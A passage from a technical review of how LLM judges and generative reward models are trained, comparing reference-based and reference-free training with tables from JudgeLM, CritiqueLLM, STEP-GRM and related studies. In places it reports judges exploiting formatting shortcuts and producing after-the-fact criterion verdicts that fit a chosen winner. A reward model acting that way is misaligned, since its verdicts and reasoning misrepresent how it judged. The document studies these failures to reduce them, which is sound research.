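Consider an idealised judge that chooses between a correct and an incorrect response purely by comparing their answers with its own. Let $p$ be the probability that its solution is right, and $q$ the probability that a wrong solution agrees with the incorrect response. If the solution agrees with neither response, the judge guesses. Its accuracy is then

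$$p + \frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{2}$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.2$, the judge is right 82% of the time, which is more often than it solves the problem. With $p = 0.1$ and the same $q$, it is right only 46% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The judge does worse than random whenever its solution agrees with the incorrect response more often than with the correct one. For example, a judge that overlooks the word "each" in Tim's problem will get 42, accept the incorrect response and reject the correct one.

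Krumdick and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since GPT-4o judged pairs less well when shown its own answer to a question it could not answer correctly.

Real judges can do more than compare the responses with their own solutions. One of the responses may expose a mistake in the judge's solution, and Whitehouse and colleagues describe traces in which the judge rechecks whether the responses are correct. Neither J1 nor RM-R1 reports accuracy separately for cases where the judge's own solution was wrong, so we don't know how often rechecking leads to a correct verdict in those cases.

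One advantage of having the judge write its own solutions is that training indirectly rewards it for solving problems correctly, because the whole trace gets a lower reward when a wrong solution leads to a wrong verdict. This effect is much weaker if the prompt already contains the right answer.

The incentive does not discourage mistakes that leave the verdict unchanged. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained without the imitation stage preferred a bare list of 11 symptoms, after writing a rubric about relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity. RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight and preferred the other response, which Chen and colleagues count as the right verdict. One reason it gave was that the list included vision loss, which it called untypical. Vision loss is a recognised complication of the disease, but this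 trace would still have earned the full reward in training.

### Reasoning compared with a supplied reference

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared judges that reason for themselves with judges that have a reference answer in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They used three small Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. They prompted the models to act as judges without training them for it, and showed them every RewardBench pair in both orders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references.

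The table gives accuracy in per cent. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations relative to that of the same model with neither reasoning nor a reference, averaged over the four categories.

| Judge | Condition | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Neither | 63.97 | 44.52 | 47.77 | 51.53 | 1.0 |
| 0.6B | Reference | 57.12 | 45.83 | 49.66 | 50.11 | 1.5 |
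| 0.6B | Reasoning | 83.03 | 46.60 | 48.11 | 70.32 | 2.2 |
| 1.7B | Neither | 86.45 | 46.60 | 71.59 | 65.79 | 1.0 |
| 1.7B | Reference | 91.55 | 49.56 | 67.91 | 74.41 | 1.4 |
| 1.7B | Reasoning | 93.02 | 60.14 | 71.69 | 86.92 | 1.8 |
| 4B | Neither | 95.11 | 60.09 | 84.19 | 77.06 | 1.0 |
| 4B | Reference | 95.11 | 70.34 | 90.00 | 85.65 | 1.4 |
| 4B | Reasoning | 96.09 | 78.78 | 87.70 | 96.08 | 1.8 |

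Averaged over the four categories, reasoning scores higher than a reference at every size, by 4.4 points for the 4B model and by more for the smaller two. The reference does better only on Safety, for the 0.6B and 4B models. Reasoning takes more compute, especially on reasoning tasks, where it uses 2.5 to 4.3 times as much as the plain prompt. The reference uses about 1.6 times as much, but that figure presumably leaves out the compute Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write it, since that model's size is not public.

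These results are encouraging for anyone who must judge without references, but they don't show that a reference wouldn't help a reasoning judge. Jayarao and colleagues did not test reasoning and a reference together, and their references may also have contained mistakes, particularly on the harder reasoning problems. In the legal tests described earlier, much stronger models such as Claude Opus 4.7 still gained several points from a reference. None of the judges in Jayarao and colleagues' study had been trained to judge, so the study supports reasoning during use but provides little evidence about what the training prompt should contain.

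### Problems the judge never solves

The most serious objection to training without references is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the judge already sometimes produces. If the judge solves a problem in 2% of its traces, a group of eight traces contains a correct solution about 15% of the time. If it never solves the problem, sampling more traces won't produce a correct solution to reinforce.

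The judge still earns rewards on such problems by guessing. If all eight verdicts are guesses, the group will contain both right and wrong ones more than 99% of the time. GRPO then makes the traces that end in a correct guess more probable, regardless of their reasoning. Over many problems the luck should average out, but the judge will keep earning rewards for relying on any superficial feature that tends to go with the better response.

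Such features do occur in training data. Chen and colleagues found that in about 30% of a widely used preference dataset, the rejected responses consistently contained a formatting marker that the accepted ones lacked. Most of the affected pairs were mathematics and code. A judge could have got them all right by looking only for the marker, so Chen and colleagues removed these pairs. A reference in the prompt would at least give the judge a legitimate way to earn the reward on problems it couldn't solve on its own.

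None of these papers answers the objection directly, but their methods suggest some replies. One is to start by training the judge to imitate traces from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues adopted this stage because weaker models trained by reinforcement learning alone often failed to find good rubrics and convincing reasoning for chat tasks. Imitation solves only part of the problem, because a few thousand traces can show a judge how to assess a response but are unlikely to teach it enough mathematics to solve problems it couldn't solve before. The ablation is consistent with this, since imitation improved accuracy on chat but slightly lowered it on reasoning.

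A second reply is that a judge often doesn't need a full solution. If one key factor decides most verdicts, as Huang and colleagues suppose, noticing a single mistake is enough. This argument works for Tim's problem, where the response visibly prices two services as one, but it is less convincing for a long proof with a subtle gap or a pair of responses that both look sound.

Developers can also start from a more capable model, which will solve more of the training problems in at least some of its traces. Chen and colleagues found that larger models gained more from their training, which is consistent with this. But a more capable model still has limits, and policies improve too, so the judge may keep getting responses to problems it cannot solve.

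The objection does not show that the judge's training prompts should include a reference, since the judge might only learn to compare answers with it. Training with a reference would help the judge evaluate answers without one only if it improved the reasoning the judge writes on its own.

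## The case for using references in training and removing them afterwards

A judge trained on labels alone sees which response is better in each case but not why. A worked solution, a rubric or an annotator's explanation contains much more information. Researchers who take a third position use such material as privileged information, so that the judge learns from it during training without needing it later.

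Chen and colleagues, who developed STEP-GRM, break a pairwise judgment into three decisions: which criteria matter, which response does better on each one, and which response is better overall. A label supervises only the overall choice, while a reference rubric can also guide the choice of criteria. Privileged material can help even when all of a judge's traces reach the wrong verdict. Outcome-only training teaches the judge nothing in that case, but a rubric could still show which parts of the traces were sensible.

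The main difficulty is getting the judge to keep what it learned after the material is removed. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools. The extra material, or privileged information, came from the recorded actions of a stronger model. Smaller models often didn't know how to use it. It could also change a model's behaviour so much that the model had trouble imitating that behaviour without it.

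One of their methods trains a single model both with and without the material in its prompt. The model writes traces with the material, and learns both to write better ones and to reproduce the good ones without the material. In the other method, on-policy self-distillation, the model writes without the material and is penalised for departing from what it would have written with it. The first method consistently beat the usual approach of imitating a stronger model and then applying reinforcement learning. The second beat it only in some cases. Judge developers have used versions of the second method, but editing the training data is an older and simpler option.

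### Rewriting critiques to remove the reference

In *CRITIQUELLM*, Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023) noticed that judges wrote vague critiques when they had no reference. To fix this, they had GPT-4 write critiques with a reference and then rewrite them as if none had been given.

They first had GPT-4 answer each query, and people checked its answers and corrected them where necessary. GPT-4 then used these references to score responses from ten models and explain each score. To convert a critique, GPT-4 removed direct comparisons with the reference but kept the useful details. It also checked that the new explanation still matched the score, and could change either. For Tim's problem, a critique might start as "the reference gives 34, but this response gives 42 because it counts only one service". The converted version might be "this response counts only one service, so its answer of 42 is wrong".

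A second prompt combined critiques of two responses into a pairwise comparison. Ke and colleagues applied the two conversions in both orders, which gave two versions of each reference-free comparison, and dropped the 7.7% of cases where the two versions had different winners. They then fine-tuned ChatGLM3-6B on about 36,000 examples. Roughly half had a reference in the prompt, so training on this mixture resembles randomly dropping references during training.

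The table shows correlations with human scores on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark of open-ended tasks. Each figure is the average of the Pearson correlations calculated across the responses to each query.

| Judge | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.523 |
| CritiqueLLM | 0.555 | 0.366 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.474 | 0.302 |
| JudgeLM-13B | 0.450 | 0.170 |
| ChatGLM3-6B (CritiqueLLM before training) | 0.223 | 0.159 |

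Training more than doubled the judge's correlation without references, so the judge did learn something it could use without them. But its correlation with references rose even more, and after training the judge still scored 0.189 lower when the reference was missing. Ke and colleagues emphasise a measure on which the judge looks better, the correlation between average scores for whole models, which was 0.954 without references and 0.995 with them. That measure covers only eight models, and averaging hides mistakes on individual responses.

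CritiqueLLM's ablation doesn't show how much the conversion contributed. In the reference-free setting, removing the check for disagreements lowered pairwise agreement with people from 58.81% to 57.44% and correlation from 0.366 to 0.361. Training on scores and labels without explanations lowered them further, to 51.56% and 0.332. A second judge, trained on critiques that GPT-4 wrote directly for each setting, comes closest to testing the conversion. On 100 pairwise cases, GPT-4 and human checkers rated CritiqueLLM's critiques as better overall than the second judge's. That comparison measures the quality of the critiques rather than the accuracy of the verdicts, and it changes both conversions at once.

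Another problem with conversion is that it removes the mention of the reference but can leave in a conclusion that only the reference made possible. A judge that can't work out Tim's saving may then learn to state answers confidently without working them out. A result from Ke and colleagues fits this worry, although it has other possible explanations. When ChatGPT revised its answers using CritiqueLLM's reference-free critiques, its overall score rose from 6.385 to 6.530, but its score fell from 6.160 to 6.000 on mathematics and from 5.318 to 5.136 on logical reasoning. Ke and colleagues checked the failures and found misleading critiques of the reasoning. GPT-4's own critiques lowered the logical reasoning score even more, to 4.455, so conversion can't be the only cause.

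### STEP-GRM: rescoring the judge's own trace

In self-distillation, the judge generates its own trace, and the same model, acting as the teacher, rates each token of that trace with access to the privileged material. The judge therefore doesn't have to imitate text written with access to the reference. In STEP-GRM, the trace lists criteria, gives a verdict on each (response A is better, response B is better, or they tie), and ends with an overall verdict.

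Call the ordinary prompt $c$ and the prompt with the reference rubric $c^+$. For each token $z_t$ in the trace, Chen and colleagues calculate how much the rubric changes its log-probability:

$$\Delta_t = \log \pi(z_t \mid c^+, z_{<t}) - \log \pi(z_t \mid c, z_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model and $z_{<t}$ is the trace up to that point. A positive gap means that the token is more likely with the rubric in view. A logistic function then turns the gap into a weight between 0 and 1, called the gate:

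$$g_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \Delta_t}}, \qquad \beta = 5$$

Suppose the judge is comparing two answers to Tim's problem and writes that a response should discount "both" services. If the rubric doubles the probability of "both" from 0.2 to 0.4, the gap is 0.69 and the gate is 0.97. If the rubric halves the probability, the gate is 0.03. If the rubric doesn't change the probability, the gate is 0.5.

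The loss is the average over the trace's $L$ tokens of the gap multiplied by the gate:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{priv}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{t=1}^{L} g_t \left[ \log \pi(z_t \mid c^+, z_{<t}) - \log \pi(z_t \mid c, z_{<t}) \right]$$

Training treats the gate as a constant. If it also holds the teacher's probabilities fixed, as is usual in distillation, it can reduce the loss only by making the judge's tokens more likely under the ordinary prompt. The gate sets how strongly each token is pushed up. Because the probabilities at each position sum to one, over many traces the tokens that the rubric supports gain probability at the expense of the others.

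Each criterion in the rubric shown to the teacher is labelled with the response it favours. If most labels favour response A, the teacher can guess the verdict without reading either response, so the rubric is close to a hint. Some of the benefit could therefore come from the labels, and Chen and colleagues did not test a rubric without the labels.

### Checking each criterion separately

A judge can choose sensible criteria and still apply them badly. To discourage this, Chen and colleagues trained a separate 4B model, the probe, to compare two responses on a single criterion. The probe sees the task, the responses and that criterion, but not the rest of the judge's rubric or its verdict. They froze the probe before the judge's reinforcement learning began, so that the two models could not gradually adopt each other's mistakes.

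If the judge lists $m$ criteria and gives verdict $\ell_i$ on criterion $i$, where the probe gives $\ell_i^p$, its criterion reward is the share on which they agree:

$$R_{\text{crit}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[\ell_i = \ell_i^p]$$

A judge that prefers A overall and marks all four criteria in A's favour earns the full outcome reward if A is the right choice, but its criterion reward is only 0.5 if the probe's verdicts are A, A, tie and B. The outcome and criterion rewards have equal weight, a smaller reward covers formatting, and the rubric loss has a weight of 0.1.

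Chen and colleagues measured the results with human feedback from the validation set of HelpSteer3, a preference dataset. Another model, Qwen3.5-Plus, turned the feedback into reference evaluations and compared the judges' traces with these evaluations. "Criteria match" measures how well the judge's criteria agree with the human ones, and "criterion accuracy" is how often its verdict is right on the criteria that match. All figures are percentages.

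| Version of the judge | Verdict accuracy | Criteria match | Criterion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
| Outcome-only training | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| Outcome and rubric, no probe | 75.56 | 32.47 | 56.45 |
| Outcome and probe, no rubric | 76.15 | 28.76 | 63.37 |
| Full method | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

Chen and colleagues interpret the fall in criterion accuracy under outcome-only training as after-the-fact justification, in which the judge picks a winner and then adjusts its verdicts on individual criteria to support that choice. Consistent with this, when training omitted the probe's reward, the outcome reward kept rising while agreement with the probe fell sharply. Accuracy against the human feedback fell too, which suggests that the drop in agreement did not arise only because the judge had begun writing criteria the probe handled poorly.

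Adding the rubric to outcome-only training mainly improves the choice of criteria, while adding the probe mainly improves the verdicts on those criteria. The probe matters more for overall verdicts, and adding the rubric to training that already includes the probe gains only 0.53 points.

The rubric's effect is also small on standard benchmarks. Without it, the 4B judge's average over RewardBench and RM-Bench falls from 79.7 to 78.9. Almost all of this drop comes from RewardBench, where the score falls from 85.3 to 83.9, while the RM-Bench score falls by 0.1. Keeping the rubric but giving every token the same weight produces an average of 79.0, so the rubric helps very little without the gate. Chen and colleagues report no margins of error for these differences.

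They also trained a policy on the 8B judge's preferences, which averaged 48.8 on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. The best policies trained with other reward models averaged 47.1. But they did not train a policy with the outcome-only judge, so this result doesn't show what the rubric or the probe contributed.

The accuracies in the table may be too high. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) cleaned the preference part of HelpSteer3 for *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* and found that about 918 of its roughly 1,553 validation examples also appeared in its training set. Chen and colleagues trained partly on HelpSteer3 and don't mention removing duplicates, so their judge may have seen some of the test cases. Any such overlap would affect every version of the judge, so the differences between versions are more trustworthy than the scores.

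### Learning from the annotator's reasons

Hong and colleagues removed these duplicates and trained their own judges on the cleaned data. As privileged information, they used the one- or two-sentence explanations that annotators wrote for each preference. They expected them to help most on subjective tasks, where the verdict depends on which criteria the judge chooses and how it weighs the criteria. On a mathematics problem, by contrast, the main criterion is obvious and the hard part is applying it.

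As in STEP-GRM, the judge writes its trace from the ordinary prompt. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the judge, then reads the trace with the explanation in its prompt. Hong and colleagues compare the full range of possible next tokens rather than only the token the judge wrote. At each position, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the judge's probabilities are from the teacher's:

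$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s_t, e)\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the ordinary prompt and the trace so far, $e$ is the explanation, and $T$ is the length of the trace. This loss includes no reward for a correct verdict, so the label affects the judge's training only through the explanation's effect on the teacher.

In a sample of 102 traces, the words that name and define criteria made up 16.7% of tokens but 44.4% of the total loss, so the training signal concentrates on the choice of criteria. Sometimes the annotator's explanation makes the teacher more certain of the next criterion. In one example, an annotator wrote that a response "correctly includes" something, and the teacher put 97% of its probability on "Correctness". In other places, the explanation makes the teacher less certain. A judge assessing a story put 83% of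 its probability on originality as the next criterion, but the annotator had stressed verifiable facts, and the teacher's probability spread to words such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

Hong and colleagues suspected that the first kind teaches the judge to memorise particular words, while the second keeps several reasonable criteria open. They measured the change in uncertainty at each position as the entropy of the judge's probabilities minus the entropy of the teacher's. Their masked version ignores the 70% of positions where this difference is largest and trains on the rest. The table compares the accuracy of 30B judges, in per cent. The outcome-only judge was trained with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO. RewardBench 2 is a newer version of RewardBench.

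| Test | Outcome-only | Self-distillation, all positions | Self-distillation, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 74.07 | 76.74 | 80.53 |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 71.79 | 78.53 | 79.16 |
| Focus (RewardBench 2) | 80.00 | 86.26 | 85.66 |
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 95.59 | 94.45 | 95.63 |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 87.43 | 81.42 | 84.15 |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.44 | 87.33 | 88.44 |
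| Average over both benchmarks | 80.31 | 80.17 | 82.50 |

The gains on chat, factuality and focus are what supporters of this position would hope for, because a label explains least in these areas. Without the mask, losses elsewhere cancel out these gains. The 4B judge did better, averaging 76.14 with outcome-only training, 77.70 with self-distillation and 79.04 when the mask was added.

Why masking works is less certain than the result itself. At 30B, five other ways of dropping 70% of positions all did worse than dropping none, which suggests that the choice of positions matters. But at 4B, keeping the positions where entropy fell most, the opposite of what Hong and colleagues recommend, scored 78.35, less than a point below their method. Hong and colleagues also appear to have compared different amounts of masking on the same benchmarks they used for their main results, which could make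 the best setting look slightly better than it is.

Self-distillation also improved the judges' choices in a test outside the benchmarks. Hong and colleagues had each 30B judge pick the best of eight pieces of creative writing through a knockout tournament. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the winners with fixed reference responses. The outcome-only judge's picks won 55.6% of the time, compared with 61.2% for self-distillation and 63.2% for self-distillation with the mask. The experiment didn't test whether a policy trained on the judges' rewards improves.

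The 4B judge did worse when trained with rubrics instead of the annotators' explanations, even though the rubrics, which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for each case, were about 7.7 times as long. Its average fell from 77.70 to 75.61 without the mask and from 79.04 to 77.65 with it. Unmasked training with rubrics was slightly worse than outcome-only training. Hong and colleagues suggest that the rubrics included criteria that had little to do with the preference, while the annotators stated the deciding reason directly.

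### Would a teacher without the reference do as well?

When a judge improves after distillation, the privileged information may not be the cause, because distillation itself can change a model. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, using models that solve mathematics problems. The teacher was a frozen copy of the student with reasoning mode on, while the student wrote its training answers with that mode off. They varied only the extra information the teacher received, then tested the students with reasoning on.

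The table shows how much Qwen3-1.7B improved on 384 test problems after 100 training steps, from a starting accuracy of 80.21%. Each row averages three or four training runs.

| What the teacher saw | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 1.80 | 0.20 to 3.47 |
| The answer to a different problem | 1.67 | 0.07 to 3.32 |
| The right answer | 2.41 | 0.86 to 3.99 |
| A polished solution | 3.10 | 1.54 to 4.73 |
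| A full reasoning trace | 2.38 | 0.91 to 3.86 |

A teacher with no reference produced more than half of the best gain, and one with a wrong answer did about as well. The student gained 1.30 points more when the teacher had the polished solution than when it had no reference, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Because both modes use the same weights, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the student mostly gained better access to reasoning it could already do. References were more useful to a second model, SmolLM3-3B, which gained an extra 2.0 points from full traces after 50 steps. But by step 100, all its trained versions had fallen below the starting model.

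The content of a reference can still matter. When Zhang and colleagues replaced two kinds of worked solution with similarly long solutions to different problems, accuracy was about two points lower than with the genuine solutions. Each comparison used only one training run. A page of irrelevant reasoning removes much of the benefit, although a wrong short answer seems to do little harm.

These results make it less likely that training with privileged information will help a judge handle problems it never solves. Zhang and colleagues also trained a student on data from an earlier project and grouped 90 competition problems by how often the untrained model had solved them in 12 attempts. Accuracy rose by 10.03 points on the problems the model had sometimes solved, but only by 0.62 points on those it had never solved.

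They also found that the same references made the student worse when it wrote long reasoning traces during training instead of short answers. With full traces as the reference, Qwen scored 75.13% after 50 steps, compared with 82.42% when it trained on short answers. The loss covered only the first 1,024 tokens in both cases, so it missed most of each long trace, which may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues switched their judge's reasoning mode off, and Hong and colleagues used models without a long reasoning mode, so neither study shows that self-distillation works for judges with long traces.

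Judging may also differ from solving problems, so the same test needs repeating with judges. STEP-GRM already provides part of that test. Its judge and teacher have the same weights and reasoning mode, so if the teacher saw the same prompt as the judge, with no rubric, every gap would be zero, every gate would be 0.5, and the pushes on different tokens would cancel out on average. The version trained without the rubric loss is therefore close to a control with a reference-free teacher, and the 0.8-point benchmark gain over it probably comes from adding the rubric.

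But it could come from something general about the rubric, such as its style or the labels that point to the winner. Hong and colleagues tested part of this by giving their teacher an explanation from a different case. At positions where the explanation had made the teacher more certain, the similarity between the teacher's top criterion and the annotator's deciding criteria fell from 0.713 to 0.647, where 1 means identical. The right explanation helped, but much of the similarity remained without it. They did not train a judge with the mismatched explanations.

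The missing control is a judge trained with rubrics or explanations from other cases, matched to the real ones in length and format. For STEP-GRM, a second control should keep the right rubric but remove its labels.

| What the teacher sees | What it would show if the real material does better |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | The material adds something beyond distillation |
| Matched material from another case | The judge learns from what the material says about this case |
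| The right rubric without its labels | The labels contribute as well as the criteria |

Each version would need several training runs because the effects may be small. In STEP-GRM, the rubric changes the benchmark score by less than one point. Zhang and colleagues ran each version three times, and their interval for the polished solution's advantage still ranged from 0.20 to 2.41.

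## Does training with a reference teach comparison instead of reasoning?

Training with references could teach a judge less about solving problems than training without them, and it could weaken abilities the judge already had. Reinforcement learning creates both risks because it strengthens whatever earns the most reward, and comparing a response with a correct reference is often more reliable than solving the problem.

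### Why comparing would win

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a judge reaches the right verdict 95% of the time when it compares the response with the reference, and 60% of the time when it solves the problem itself. Right verdicts earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0. In a group of eight traces, with four of each kind, the average reward is

$$\frac{0.95 + 0.60}{2} = 0.775$$

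Comparing traces average 0.175 above the mean reward, and solving traces average 0.175 below it. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation, about 0.42, so the average advantage is +0.42 for comparing and −0.42 for solving. The update then shifts probability from solving to comparing.

The effect gets stronger as comparing spreads. If the judge compares in a share $s$ of its traces, the average reward is $0.60 + 0.35s$, so solving falls $0.35s$ below the average. When one trace in ten uses comparison, the average advantages are +0.65 for comparing and −0.07 for solving. When nine in ten do, they are +0.13 and −1.13. Training therefore makes comparing the judge's usual method even if the judge compares only occasionally at first.

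Once the judge always compares, all eight verdicts are right in $0.95^8$, or about 66%, of its groups. Every advantage in these groups is zero, so the judge learns nothing from them. The other groups mostly train it to compare more carefully. A judge that solves every problem at 60% accuracy gets eight identical rewards in under 2% of its groups, so it can still learn from almost every case.

However, the reward does not penalise reasoning in itself. A judge that worked out its own solution before checking the response against the reference would be right about as often as one that only compared. It might keep solving problems this way after training, but training would do little to improve its solutions, because the judge would follow the reference even when its own solution was wrong.

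It is also unclear how much of this would carry over to prompts without a reference, since the updates change what the judge does when a reference is present. When all the advantages are zero, the only term left in GRPO's loss is the penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model, which tends to preserve existing abilities. The main harm may therefore be that the judge learns less than it could have. Self-distillation avoids the incentive to compare instead of reason, because the judge writes its traces without the reference.

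Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM-27B by reinforcement learning on prompts that contained only the task and the responses. On PPE Correctness, its accuracy was 59.8% without the right answer in its prompt and 91.6% with it. Using more computation instead of supplying the answer helped much less. Combining the scores from 32 traces gave 60.4%, and using only the eight traces that a second model rated highest gave 64.7%.

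The last column of this table shows an estimate of how often all eight verdicts in a group would be right if every trace had the accuracy in the previous column.

| Part of PPE Correctness | Without reference | With reference | Groups with eight right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 55.6% | 99.8% | 98% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 64.8% | 98.2% | 86% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 68.8% | 97.5% | 82% |
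| MBPP-Plus (programming) | 50.1% | 86.6% | 32% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 59.8% | 75.9% | 11% |

These estimates are rough because a judge's accuracy varies from problem to problem, but on GPQA the judge does only slightly better than guessing without a reference and is almost never wrong when it sees the reference answer. Training on such questions with references would greatly reward the judge for comparing responses to the reference, and once it had learned to do that, it would have almost nothing left to learn. The incentive to compare is much weaker on IFEval, where many different responses can satisfy the same instruction, so a single reference is less useful for judging them.

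### Judges that compare without training

Judges can start comparing without special training. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested prompted judges on whether an AI agent had passed the right values to a tool, such as a date to a booking system. The experiment varied whether the judge had a reference and whether it reasoned before answering. The best score, 96.01, came with a reference and with reasoning switched off. In another test, the judge received only the expected value from the reference. Where the reference stated a value, the score fell by just 1.39 points, so nearly all of the reference's benefit came from that value rather than the surrounding text.

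*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 "System-1" decision models, named after the psychological term for fast, intuitive thinking. With a reference, 11 of them scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, a set of response pairs, and did not differ significantly from a Claude Opus judge. On RewardBench 2, where many tasks have no single checkable answer, 11 of the 14 did worse with a reference than with a checklist. So a judge can get high rewards with very little reasoning when the answer is checkable.

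A judge can also compare an answer with the reference when it could have checked the answer directly. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges looked for factual errors in summaries of articles. When they had both the article and a good reference summary, they appeared to rely mainly on the reference, even though only the article could show whether a sentence was true.

All three experiments used judges without training them further, so their results don't show what training with references does. They do make it more plausible that, as the illustration assumes, a judge already compares answers with the reference in some of its traces when training begins.

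### JudgeLM's crossed test

In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) ran the crossed test that separates the effect of training from the difficulty of the test. They sampled 105,000 tasks from public datasets, collected answers from 11 open models and drew a pair of answers for each task. GPT-4 scored each pair twice, with and without a reference answer in its prompt, and explained its scores. Zhu's team then fine-tuned Vicuna models to reproduce these scores and explanations. The answer with the higher score wins, and equal scores count as a tie.

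For the crossed test, Zhu and colleagues trained 7B judges on 3,500 examples and tested them on 5,000 other pairs. They trained one judge without references. They trained another with references and the judgments GPT-4 made using them, which they call reference support. They trained a third with reference drop, which randomly replaces examples that have a reference with their reference-free versions.

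In the table, agreement is the percentage of verdicts that match GPT-4's, and consistency is the percentage that stay the same when the two answers swap places. Position bias is the difference between the percentage of pairs in which swapping shows that the judge leans towards whichever answer comes first and the percentage in which it leans towards whichever comes second.

| Reference in training | Reference in the test | Agreement | Consistency | Position bias |
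|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 75.87 | 73.45 | 13.11 |
| Yes | No | 75.69 | 73.40 | 15.18 |
| Randomly dropped | No | 76.86 | 77.13 | 11.73 |
| No | Yes | 73.09 | 67.75 | 26.63 |
| Yes | Yes | 80.15 | 81.23 | 4.33 |
| Randomly dropped | Yes | 80.35 | 81.24 | 4.20 |

When tested without references, the judge trained with them scores only 0.18 points lower than the judge trained without them, a difference of about nine of the 5,000 pairs. Their consistency is also almost identical. The reference-trained judge has a larger position bias, 15.18 against 13.11, so it may rely slightly more on the order of the answers when it has no reference to compare them with. That difference is small, and a second training run might not reproduce it.

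The failure is much larger when the judge trained without references is given one. Its agreement with GPT-4 is 7.06 points lower than the reference-trained judge's on the same test. Swapping the order of the answers changes its verdict in almost a third of the pairs. It favors whichever answer comes first in 29.44% of pairs and whichever comes second in only 2.81%. In this experiment, judges had to be trained to use a reference, and that training barely affected their verdicts without one.

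Zhu and colleagues instead describe the results as format bias, meaning that a judge does poorly whenever the test format differs from the training format. They hypothesize that training with references encourages a judge to rely on outside knowledge, while training without them pushes it to rely on what it learned in pretraining. But the reference-trained judge's fall from 80.15 to 75.69 reflects the test much more than the training, because a judge that had never seen a reference scored only 75.87 on the reference-free test.

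Reference drop gave the highest agreement in both tests. In the test without references, it scored 1.17 points higher than training with a reference every time and 0.99 points higher than training with none. The 0.99-point gain is hard to explain if references teach comparison instead of reasoning, but one run per version is not enough to show that mixing prompts with and without references helps.

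### Separate labels, and a pool that contained the reference

The two halves of the table probably use different labels. GPT-4 judged each pair separately with and without the reference, and Zhu and colleagues report that its scores and judgments differed for most examples. They also describe judging with and without references as two "sub-benchmarks". Although they re-annotated the 5,000 test pairs themselves, the agreement they report is with GPT-4. If each test uses its own set of GPT-4 judgments, scores can be compared fairly only between judges on the same test.

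The reference-free judge's score fell from 75.87 to 73.09 when it received a reference, but the reference may not have done harm. Three judges from outside the project also scored lower on the test with references: GPT-3.5 by 2.37 points, Auto-J by 1.96 and PandaLM by 4.84. That test uses a second set of labels, which may simply be harder to match, or all of these judges may have used references poorly. The 7.06-point gap between judges on the same test is not affected by the change in labels.

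The data also favour comparison because Zhu and colleagues added the reference answer to the 11 models' answers before they drew the pairs. If every answer was equally likely to be drawn, the reference was one of the two candidates in about one pair in six. A judge with the reference in its prompt could recognise that candidate by matching the text, which may account for some of the high agreement in the last two rows.

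The labels also measure agreement with GPT-4, not correctness. If reference-trained judges had mainly learned to match answers, references should help most on mathematics. For the fully trained 33B judge, agreement was 0.36 points higher with references than without on mathematics, but 1.96 points higher on common-sense questions and 1.78 on writing. However, GPT-4 may have made mistakes on mathematics that the judge learned to copy, and the change of labels also affects these comparisons.

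### What a test of 2023 judges can show about reasoning

JudgeLM writes its scores before its explanation, so the explanation cannot change them. The crossed test shows how references affect verdicts that the judge gives without first writing out its reasoning, whereas current generative reward models often work through a problem first. Zhu and colleagues also trained one judge, without references, to explain before scoring. Its agreement was 75.54, close to the 75.87 of the usual order, while its position bias was 4.50 instead of 13.11. They did not repeat the crossed test with this order.

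The training was also supervised. Each judge learned to reproduce text that GPT-4 had written, so training did not reward the judge's own attempts to compare answers with the reference or solve the problem. A supervised judge can still come to depend on a reference if the reference helps predict the scores, but not through the feedback loop in the illustration.

A training set of 3,500 examples may have been too small to change how the judges assess answers. Before training, Vicuna-13B failed to produce a usable pair of scores for 77% of the test questions, so much of the early learning was probably about the task and its format. The experiment therefore also lacks a good baseline for measuring abilities lost in training. Prometheus has such a baseline, and its reference-trained judge still beat its starting model when tested without references.

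Other results in the JudgeLM paper suggest that a cost may appear with more data. Zhu and colleagues trained plain judges on 100,000 examples without references. They also trained judges on the full dataset with all their methods, which included reference support, reference drop and swapping the order of the answers. These are the agreement scores when neither kind of judge had a reference in the test:

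| Size | Trained without references | Trained with all the methods | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 83.71 | 81.11 | −2.60 |
| 13B | 85.87 | 84.33 | −1.54 |
| 33B | 90.06 | 89.03 | −1.03 |

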